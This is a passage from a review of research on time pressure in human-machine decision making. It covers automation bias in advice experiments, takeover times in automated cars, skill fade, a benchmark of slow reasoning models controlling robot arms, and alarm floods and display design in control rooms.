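Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a judgement they make at work. They assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with a machine's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The machine's estimates reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it outright), the weight participants gave the machine's advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The difference is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

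The researchers also counted cases in which wrong advice appeared to overturn a correct judgement about whether tumour cells exceeded 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. They found 38 such cases in 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, with 19 on timed images and 19 on untimed ones. The average error in these cases was 28 points under the countdown and 19 points without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with so few cases, the difference is less than one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

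The 7 per cent figure is also hard to compare with other studies. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the machine was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate was higher among assessments where the machine was wrong. But an expert's estimate of the same image may change over two weeks without any advice, so the advice may not have caused all of the changes counted. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a related analysis, found that pathologists relied more on advice that repeated their own mistake, and that time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency.

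*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments on other tasks. In one, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject a machine's plan for assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. People with less time caught fewer of the machine's errors. In the other, Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Less time harmed performance with and without a decision aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage study as evidence that people rely less on a machine when time is short. Both descriptions can be true, since a person may reject more advice overall and still accept a lot of bad advice.

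Luggage screening also shows why omission errors might increase faster than commission errors when screeners have less time. A screener can check a machine's alarm by looking at the one place it marked, but has to search the whole image to find an object the machine missed. These experiments do not measure the two kinds of error separately at several time limits, so they do not test this prediction.

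### Fast and slow cues

The speed of a machine's advice may affect how people fail when the advice is wrong. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people in virtual reality headsets watched the view from a drone flying over dim countryside and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets, with 2.5 seconds for each. The machine coloured the aiming mark red for a target and blue for a non-target. In some blocks of trials, the colour appeared at once and was right 78 per cent of the time. In others, it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90 per cent of the time.

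When the cue was correct, people were right 87 per cent of the time with the fast cue and 90 per cent with the slow one. When the cue was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50 per cent with the fast cue and 61 per cent with the slow one. Baker and colleagues call the failure with the fast cue "blind compliance". They attribute the failure with the slow cue to hesitation, because people had already begun to form their own view when the cue contradicted it.

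The word "blind" is too strong. With only two possible answers, anyone who always followed a wrong cue would score zero, so an accuracy of 50 per cent means that people resisted about half the time. Some may also have settled on an answer before the slow cue appeared, giving it less chance to mislead them. The cues differed in reliability as well as speed, but this probably does not explain the result, because people should have had more reason to trust the slow cue and still resisted it more often.

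Baker and colleagues then combined individual answers to simulate teams. Teams of eight reached 74 per cent accuracy when the fast cue was wrong and 100 per cent when the slow cue was wrong. A shared cue plausibly undermines a team vote, because it can mislead everyone at once. But the 100 per cent figure comes from only about 15 wrong slow cues per person, and recombining the same 17 people into thousands of teams adds no new observations. If eight people were each right 61 per cent of the time and made independent errors, a simple majority vote would be right only about 73 per cent of the time. Something else, such as the way the simulation weighted votes by response time, must therefore explain much of the perfect score.

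### A chatbot for ten minutes or thirty

Decisions that require reading and argument show a different pattern. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 online volunteers to act as city councillors. They had 10 or 30 minutes to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, and to justify the decision in an essay based on seven documents of varying quality. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors and repetition.

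| Chatbot available | Mean essay score, 10 minutes | Mean essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People who had the chatbot from the start tended to score higher when time was short and lower when it was plentiful. This reversal is statistically strong (p < 0.001) but explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. The comparisons within each time limit are weaker. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it late, but not than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay score was significant, but people who had the chatbot throughout remembered less. They correctly summarised about two of the seven documents afterwards, compared with three for people who never had it.

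The chatbot had this effect even though Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where it misrepresented a document. Among people who started with the chatbot, those given 30 minutes produced at most 0.3 more arguments that it had not supplied than those given 10 minutes, compared with about two more among people who started alone. This resembles an omission error, in that people tended to leave out arguments the chatbot had not raised, and it did the most harm when they had time to find those arguments themselves.

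When people had half an hour, the one advantage of late access to the chatbot was that their essays were less one-sided than those written without it. The number of arguments was about the same. Some people who had argued only against the company's offer asked the chatbot for the pros and cons and added points in favour of the offer. When people had ten minutes, late access left them just over three minutes with the chatbot, and 38 per cent of that group reported that they could not use it effectively.

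### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed volunteers images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to classify one and decide whether to fire on it from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their minds. They reversed their choice in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The experiment made people uncertain by showing the images briefly, but it did not compare different deadlines. It shows that committing to an answer first does not stop people who are unsure of it from being swayed by bad advice.

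Salatino and colleagues varied the deadline, giving 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike, with or without machine advice. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios that clearly justified an attack, 2 per cent of those that clearly did not, and 60 per cent of "moral" scenarios, which set the military benefit and the danger to allied troops against harm to civilians or infrastructure.

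The paper reports no effect of the deadline or the advice on how often participants attacked. It does report effects on how responsible they felt, rated from −100 to 100. Average ratings fell from 75 without advice to 69 with it, and from 73 with a 15-second deadline to 71 with a 4-second one. Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that people over-rely on the machine, but they do not report how often people followed its advice, and a person may feel slightly less responsible and still make the same decision. Investigations of real target approval provide separate evidence about lethal decisions.

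### The cost of slowing people down

Requiring people to answer before they see advice is the best-tested remedy, but its drawbacks depend on the task. With the timer running, Swaroop's volunteers took 55 seconds a puzzle when they had to answer first and 41 when they saw the advice first. Answering first made them follow poor advice less often, but their scores were not significantly better. If cases arrived at random at 60 an hour, the queueing formula for a single reviewer gives a mean delay of about 2 minutes at the faster speed and 11 at the slower one. A hospital or control room would accept the longer delay for little gain in average accuracy.

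Answering before seeing the advice may be worth the extra time for some people and cases. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how much poor advice they followed. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised the scores of the more reliant half from 55 to 70 per cent. The other half scored about the same either way and were quicker when they saw the advice first. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in for the next ten, so a system could in principle adapt to its user. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody in the study used an adaptive system.

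Experts may lose less time by answering first. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared people who saw a machine's findings from the start when reading X-ray images with people who gave their own diagnosis first. Swaroop and colleagues report that the two groups took about the same time. They add that experts who have already reached an answer may pay less attention to the advice, even when it is right.

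The effect of a forced pause depends on whether it comes before or after the advice. A pause beforehand gives people time to form their own view, as Baker's slow cue may have done, while a pause afterwards gives them time to be persuaded. In Cao's experiment, people given time after the advice followed the machine more often. That helps if the machine is usually right and the person is stubborn, but it does little to protect against convincing errors. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes giving people more time when the machine is less confident. Swaroop and colleagues report that the extra time in that study helped people move away from the machine's prediction and use their own knowledge. The method saves time on easy cases, but it gives people the least time to catch errors the machine makes with high confidence.

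Explanations also take time to read. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that some combinations of pressure and explanation improved people's use of advice and others worsened it. Swaroop's machine gave a very short explanation, a single intermediate symptom that people could check against the rules. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first still followed 59 per cent of the poor recommendations. The study had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether the explanation helped. To be useful under time pressure, an explanation must at least be faster to check than the problem is to solve from scratch.

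### When people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with machine help did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone. Combinations tended to fall short of that standard on decisions. They did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, and on tasks where people alone had outperformed the machine.

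Later experiments suggest that these averages depend on the time available and on who is using the machine. Zhi's participants were creating text, but when they had half an hour, those with the chatbot from the start did no better than those without it. In Swaroop's timed experiment, the half of participants who relied less on the machine beat both the machine alone and unaided people, while the half who relied more did not beat the machine. That comparison is partly circular, because rejecting poor advice makes people count as less reliant and also raises their scores. Most of the pattern remained when Swaroop and colleagues classified people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the next ten, which is more convincing evidence.

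Most of these participants had little at stake. Swaroop's volunteers received $7, with a $3 bonus for the top scorer in each group. The simulated strikes harmed no one. Many participants were also new to the task. Rosbach's more experienced pathologists gave the machine's estimate less weight, so studies of novices may overstate how readily experts follow advice. The decisions took between a few seconds and half an hour, which is too short to reproduce the boredom of a long shift.

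The advice was also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate in a system they used. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Baker's fast cue was wrong 22 per cent of the time. If a chatbot was right 95 per cent of the time and people used it just as Shaw and Nave's participants used theirs, they would get about 69 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent alone. But they might well check it less, since Salatino and colleagues cite earlier research that links higher reliability to greater over-reliance. If advice is wrong once in a thousand cases, a person who works through 30 puzzles in an experiment will probably never see an error.

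## Simulator studies of takeover and time limits

In most of the advice experiments, people were already working on the problem when the machine made a mistake, but a driver in an automated car may be reading a newspaper. *Conditional automation* lets the driver do this until the car issues a takeover request, usually because it cannot handle a situation. *Partial automation* steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and may get no takeover request.

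### From the request to stable control

After a takeover request, the driver looks from the other task to the road and puts hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. The driver also has to work out what is happening, choose between braking and steering, and carry out the choice. The takeover is complete only when the car is moving steadily under the driver's control, but *takeover time* normally covers only the period from the request to the first deliberate input. Many studies define that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent.

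*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* describes an experiment in which UDV, the accident research arm of Germany's insurers, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a static simulator. The table shows how long it took for 90 per cent of highly distracted drivers to complete each step.

| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
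| Switch off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| First glance at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Drivers can return their hands to the wheel early because the movement is the same whatever has happened. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite evidence that the time drivers take to get physically ready changes little from one situation to another. Understanding the situation takes longer because drivers must gather information from the road ahead, the mirrors and the instruments. In laboratory work for a doctoral thesis, Lu (2019) found that people's awareness of the surrounding cars kept improving until they had viewed the scene for 7 to 12 seconds. A glance at a mirror does not prove that the driver understood what was in it, so even the last row of the table may understate the time drivers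 need.

### Five seconds, seven seconds or no hurry

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. BMW employees rode at 120 kilometres per hour in a moving simulator while doing a visual task on a screen. The car ahead then swerved to reveal an accident blocking the lane, and a request to take over sounded 5 or 7 seconds before the driver's car would have hit it. The researchers compared 28 of these drivers with 13 who had driven the same route by hand, with no warning sound.

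Drivers given 5 seconds' warning first braked after 2.1 seconds on average and first steered after 2.3. Drivers given 7 seconds braked after 3.1 and steered after 3.7, so they used about half of the extra two seconds before braking and kept the rest for the manoeuvre. In the 5-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty, but drivers who didn't look could have hit a car in their blind spot.

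Drivers returning from automation also handled the car more roughly. Their peak acceleration, counting braking and cornering together, averaged 6.8 metres per second squared with 5 seconds' warning and 5.7 with 7 seconds, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for the manual drivers. This was partly because they started late. At the moderate braking rate that Texas road designers assume, a car at this speed must start braking 4.9 seconds before impact to stop. Drivers therefore had 0.1 seconds to decide after the shorter warning and 2.1 after the longer one. The average driver took longer than that in both cases, and so had to brake hard or change lanes. The comparison groups had only five and eight manual drivers, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times could be due to chance.

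Drivers take much longer to resume control when nothing is wrong. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the system, then resume control when prompted. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and about 800 metres in the longest. Drivers with another task were slower, and their times varied more. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues put the median increase in takeover time without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the task.

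These results show why a designer should not use a warning time from emergency experiments for a routine motorway exit. Eriksson warned that a lead time of seven seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly with no crash to avoid. The slowest driver may not have needed the full 25.7 seconds, however, since some drivers may have finished a sentence before taking over.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and averages by experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, though few studies made that comparison. They took 1.35 seconds longer to respond when given a longer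 time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit.

A designer who works from the 2.72-second mean will leave many drivers short of time, because it is a mean of group means, and conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread. Most of the experiments were also urgent, and urgent conditions averaged 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds for those with little urgency. The most important limitation is that the mean measures when people first acted, and most drivers in Gold's study acted before they had checked the lane they were entering.

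Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits every driver and situation. Studies recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, and several find the popular 7 seconds too short. Their alternative is

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

In the studies compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer gives the driver time to understand the situation and manoeuvre, and allows for errors in the prediction. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The larger difficulty is that a car cannot warn of an obstacle before its sensors detect it, although it can give a minute's notice of its exit. Some cars give far less warning than any of these budgets. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars issued their requests on average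 only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane.

### What happens on real roads

The largest recent collection of takeovers comes from ordinary driving. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 users of partial automation and analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or behind another car. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off, so the moment when control formally passes to the driver is a poor marker of when the driver reacted.

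It is also a poor marker of safety. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. They measured *time to collision*, the time until the cars would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. This is partly because Wang and Zhou chose cases in which the gap was already closing, and such a gap usually keeps closing until the driver has braked enough. The drivers had also chosen when to step in, so most were presumably watching the road. A distracted driver responding to a takeover request would be less prepared.

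Drivers were more likely to take over when the car ahead grew in their view faster than a model of human braking predicted. This fits the account of emergency braking in *A farewell to brake reaction times*.

The type of hazard may affect drivers' responses more than some distractions do. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), simulator drivers encountered a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle while having a conversation, doing a memory task or only driving. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and the second tasks had smaller effects. A pedestrian may stop, turn back or keep walking, so the driver has more to predict. The result does not show that using a phone while driving is safe, because conversation and memory tasks leave the eyes free. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, drivers supervising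 partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers did, and with less time left before a collision.

### Seeing the hazard and hitting it

Driver-monitoring systems commonly check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands on the wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, showed that a driver can meet both conditions and still crash. In three experiments on a test track, 106 people supervised highly reliable automation in a real car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

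Victor and colleagues, most of them at Volvo Cars, attribute this to expectation. The drivers saw the object but did not grasp that they had to act, apparently because the car had dealt with everything until then. In terms of situation awareness, they wrongly predicted what would happen next. The 28 per cent covers both objects, and some drivers may have judged the bag not worth avoiding. With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent. Even 19 per cent would be alarming for a system that relies on its driver as the backup.

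Acting too soon can also cause a crash. *Participants’ Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes two small experiments in which some people seemed to give up accuracy for speed. In the first, 24 drivers played Tetris until the car signalled them to take over. They were on a motorway where a broken-down vehicle blocked the middle lane and dense traffic filled the left one. Eight of the drivers had a display that showed a red wall across the left lane and a green arrow pointing to the empty right lane. Three of the eight swerved left and crashed, two of them immediately.

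The cues disappeared as soon as a driver took over, so those who took over fastest had the least time to read them. Usai and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may have missed or misunderstood the display. The display was not the only influence, since four of seven drivers without the coloured guidance also swerved left. None of the nine drivers whose car handed back control at once did so. That car began slowing immediately, which may have given them more time, but the groups are too small to confirm this.

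In the second experiment, eight people collected objects in a virtual warehouse, knowing that the researchers were timing them. Whenever they left a marked path, their view pulsed red and an alarm beeped. They spent an average of 18.6 seconds off the path with these signals, only slightly less than the 19.9 seconds without them. One person understood the beeping but ignored it to save time. Only three recognised the signals as warnings and then kept to the path. Since nobody had explained the signals, they probably failed mainly because people didn't understand them, rather than because people were in a hurry.

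An experiment on recognising objects in road traffic gives a better idea of the average effect of time pressure. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports that unaided people had an error rate of 20 per cent with a 5-second limit and 15 per cent with a limit of either 6 or 8 seconds.

### Expected emergencies, no danger and short sessions

Volunteers in a takeover experiment know that something will probably happen. Gold and colleagues told their participants that the automation was flawless, but had already let them practise responding to a takeover request. Eriksson and Stanton issued requests 30 to 45 seconds apart. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, people responded one second faster the second time, which suggests that repeated trials underestimate how long a driver would take to respond after months without a request.

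Drivers in a simulator face no physical danger. Real danger might speed them up or make them panic, so the direction of the error is unclear. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, a 2026 eye-tracking study, used recorded video, which is even further from real driving, and lists the absence of vehicle control, consequences and perceived risk among its limitations. Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators did not give significantly different takeover times. This is some reassurance about screens and moving platforms, but only 5 of their 129 studies used real cars, and even a test track is safer than a motorway. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the experimental mean, though those drivers may have been paying closer attention.

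Short sessions don't show how boredom and sleep affect takeover. Gold's drivers received their takeover request after about 14 minutes, so the experiment ended at about the point where fatigue begins. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, drivers of an automated car began to show fatigue in their faces after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

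A central concern of Bainbridge's 1983 critique was what years of automation do to skill, which no half-hour experiment can show. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice. An experienced operator steadies a process with a few well-timed corrections, while one who is out of practice overcorrects and makes it swing, much as in the model of delayed steering. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

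The driving experiments support only part of this. They show that automation can make a takeover hard before any skill has faded. Gold's volunteers drove worse after 15 minutes of automation because they had lost track of the traffic; that is too little time to forget how to drive. Victor's drivers knew how to brake but did not see the need.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even where they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental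 tasks.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found a greater loss of manual flying skill. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can become less precise and remain competent. Neither followed the same pilots over time, and long-haul crews differ from short-haul crews in more than practice. On this evidence, Bainbridge was right that skills fade, but the ability to work out what is happening seems more fragile than the ability to handle the controls. The crew of Air France 447 needed both abilities when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

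### When the machine is too slow

All these studies assume a quick machine and a slow person. But a *reasoning model*, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, can be slower than the person. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 18 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as turning off milk before it boils over or catching a falling cup. Each task has an *action window*, the period in which the robot must achieve the goal, and the simulation keeps running while the model is still working on its answer.

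In real time, five people operating the arms by remote control scored 85.4 per cent, and all eight AI set-ups scored zero. The researchers then counted only a tenth or a hundredth of the AI's computing time, while the arms moved at their normal speed. The table gives the results for an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to choose each arm movement directly.

| How the window opens | Average window | People, real time | AI, real time | AI, 1/10 of computing time | AI, 1/100 of computing time |
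|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own action opens it | 21.8 s | 91.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| Visible cues come first | 18.1 s | 97.8% | 0% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Without warning | 2.2 s | 67.2% | 0% | 11.6% | 52.3% |
| All tasks | – | 85.4% | 0% | 23.3% | 46.1% |

The agent took about 12 seconds over each decision. In a 21.8-second window it could finish only one, and most tasks need several. When decision time was scaled to a hundredth, each decision took 0.12 seconds, which allows about 18 in a 2.2-second window if movement is ignored. This explains the sharp rise on sudden events. Slowness was not the agent's only weakness, because it still failed more than half the time and the best set-up reached only 50.8 per cent.

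Many tasks give no credit for partial progress, so the zeros exaggerate the gap in one respect. The human operators had also practised some of the tasks and watched recordings of successes and failures. But the timing rules favoured the AI by excluding some of the time spent waiting for remote models to respond. Every set-up used high or very high reasoning effort. With less reasoning, a model might finish more tasks or make worse choices.

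A reasoning model that supervises a fast process is much like a driver who is reading a newspaper when asked to take over the car. It has to look, interpret and choose while the situation changes, and each further look uses some of the remaining time. In one run, the agent had 7.1 seconds left to turn off the milk, and each decision took 5 seconds. It acted at once and succeeded, whereas looking again before deciding would have taken 10 seconds.

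One way around this delay is for the model to plan its actions in advance. In another set-up, a model spent a simulated 4.1 seconds writing a short program, which then entered a code in 1.4 seconds without consulting the model again. Like the planned movements in the animal simulations, this avoids waiting for feedback at every step, but it works only for events the program covers. For sudden events, a simple dedicated controller, such as automatic emergency braking, is better than a model that needs 12 seconds to decide.

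A faster model would not necessarily act sooner. When Zhan and colleagues cut the agent's computing time from a tenth to a hundredth, its score fell on 17 per cent of the task instances. In one conveyor-belt task, it spent 3.2 seconds less on computing before first closing the gripper but 4.4 seconds more on extra looks and arm movements, a delay that timing only the model's answers would have missed.

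## Experiments on displays, alarms and approval requests

A person who has enough time and understands a process well can still lose control of it because of the interface. The interface may present too much information, show the wrong information, or accept only a crude reply, such as yes or no, from someone who has more to say.

### Rising input rates

Around 1960 James G. Miller, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, built a machine to overload people with information. A projector showed arrows in up to eight slots on a ground-glass screen, at one to 24 frames a second. Each arrow could point in eight directions, and each slot had its own set of eight buttons, from which the person had to press the one that matched the arrow.

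Miller expected the rate of correct output to match the input rate at first, then level off and finally fall towards zero. An ideal communication channel would stay at its maximum, but people who tried to keep up became confused and got less done than at a slower speed. Miller put a person's limit as low as 6 bits per second, close to the 5 that Zheng and Meister list for choosing between responses to signals. One arrow in one slot carries 3 bits, so this limit is two arrows a second.

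Miller also listed the ways people cope. The examples below apply the list to a control room.

| Way of coping | What an operator might do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Ignore some alarms | The ignored alarm may be the important one |
| Error | Respond to an alarm wrongly | The plant may get worse |
| Queueing | Leave alarms for a quieter moment | The decision window may close first |
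| Filtering | Read only high-priority alarms | The priorities may not suit this fault |
| Approximation | Conclude only that "something is wrong with the cooling" | The response is less exact |
| Several channels | Share the alarms with a colleague | The two have to coordinate |
| Escape | Silence the alarms altogether | All warning is lost |

Miller (1960), in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology*, claimed that similar performance curves appear at every level from the nerve cell to the group. This goes too far, because researchers cannot count the bits in a nerve cell's pulses without knowing its code, so a similar curve may have a different cause. The psychologist Donald Laming objected in 1968 that the engineers' idea of capacity assumes a perfectly coded message and unlimited time to code it, neither of which people have in these experiments.

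The limit also depends heavily on the interface. In a 1959 experiment by Leonard, people rested their fingers on small metal levers and pressed whichever one vibrated. They were as quick with eight levers as with two, although eight possibilities carry three times as much information. The vibration reached the finger that had to respond, so people had almost nothing to work out before pressing. In Miller's task, they had to read a direction, find the right set of buttons and pick one of eight. Mowbray and Rhoades found in the same year that enough practice had a similar effect, making people as quick to choose among four lights as between two.

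In studies of prediction without a time limit, people's accuracy mostly stayed level or rose as they received more information. Miller's curve therefore describes information that arrives too fast, as in an alarm flood.

### Alarm floods

When a pump stops in a chemical plant, the flow falls, pressures change and temperatures drift. Each reading crosses its own limit and sets off its own alarm, so a single fault can produce dozens. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds.

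Industrial guidance sets far lower limits. *EEMUA 191*, a guide from a British association of equipment users, rates an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running. After a major upset, it rates fewer than 10 alarms in the first ten minutes as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. The American standard *ISA-18.2* sets the most an operator can manage at an average of two alarms in ten minutes. It defines an alarm flood as beginning when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do.

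The queueing model helps explain why the everyday limits seem so generous. An operator who gets two alarms in ten minutes and needs a minute for each spends only a fifth of the time on them, which leaves time to run the plant and handle bursts of alarms.

These limits come more from engineering judgement and surveys of operators than from experiments, and there is little controlled evidence on how to relieve an alarm flood. O'Hara and colleagues reported one of the better tests in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2000. Six two-person crews of professional operators each worked through 16 trials in a nuclear plant simulator in Norway. The researchers varied how the alarms appeared, how many redundant ones the computer removed, and whether operators could still call up the removed ones. The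 operators clearly preferred some designs to others, but the designs made little consistent difference to how well they ran the plant.

The study had only six crews, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Trained crews may also turn to the plant's other displays when the alarm list becomes useless, a mixture of Miller's filtering and escape. If so, removing redundant alarms helps only to the extent that operators were still using the list. An alarm system also covers only the faults for which an engineer has set a limit.

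### Showing what must balance

Suppose 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 7 flow out. The tank should gain 3 litres a minute. If the level stays steady, water is escaping, but no alarm will sound if every reading is within its normal range. An operator looking at three separate dials has to remember how they are related and do the subtraction. A display can instead show the inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line whose slope gives the expected change in level. If the line slopes but the level does not move, the operator can see that something is wrong.

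This is the idea behind *ecological interface design*, which the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992. The designer starts with the purpose of the plant, then works down through the physical laws it must obey, such as conservation of mass and energy, and the general functions of its equipment to the individual pumps and valves. The display shows all these levels and the links between them. An unforeseen leak still upsets the mass balance shown on the display, so this partly removes the need to list every disturbance in advance, which is the main obstacle to applying Ashby's law.

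Vicente and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated process in which people used pumps, valves and heaters to supply warm water from two tanks. One display showed only the state of the equipment. The other also showed the flows of mass and energy and the plant's goals. In a 1995 experiment, people watched faults develop and diagnosed them better with the fuller display. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente then had six people operate the process almost daily for six months, half with each display. During normal operation, the two groups were about equally fast on average, but those with the equipment-only display were less consistent and occasionally took far longer than usual. When faults occurred, the group with the fuller display detected them sooner and diagnosed them more accurately.

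With three people in each group, one able participant could account for much of the difference. The fuller display also contained more information, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the added facts from the effect of how they were drawn. The researchers found that people using the fuller display could gain a deeper knowledge of the process if they reflected on what they saw, but could end up with a shallow one if they only reacted to the shapes on the screen.

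Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008) ran a more realistic test in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*. Licensed operators ran the turbine side of a simulated boiling-water reactor using ecological displays, traditional displays or a modern set designed around their tasks. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in events that the plant's designers and procedures had not anticipated, but had no such general advantage in familiar events, for which operators already had procedures. Because operators need time to reason from a mass balance, these displays suit faults that develop over minutes better than faults that develop in seconds.

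### Choosing what to leave out

When there is too little time to look at everything, a computer can select what to show. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked out a method for the flight controllers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems from Houston. The computer holds one model of what is probably wrong and another of what the controller believes from the current display. It then estimates

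value of showing an item = expected result of the person's action after seeing it − expected result of their action without it − cost of the time spent reading it.

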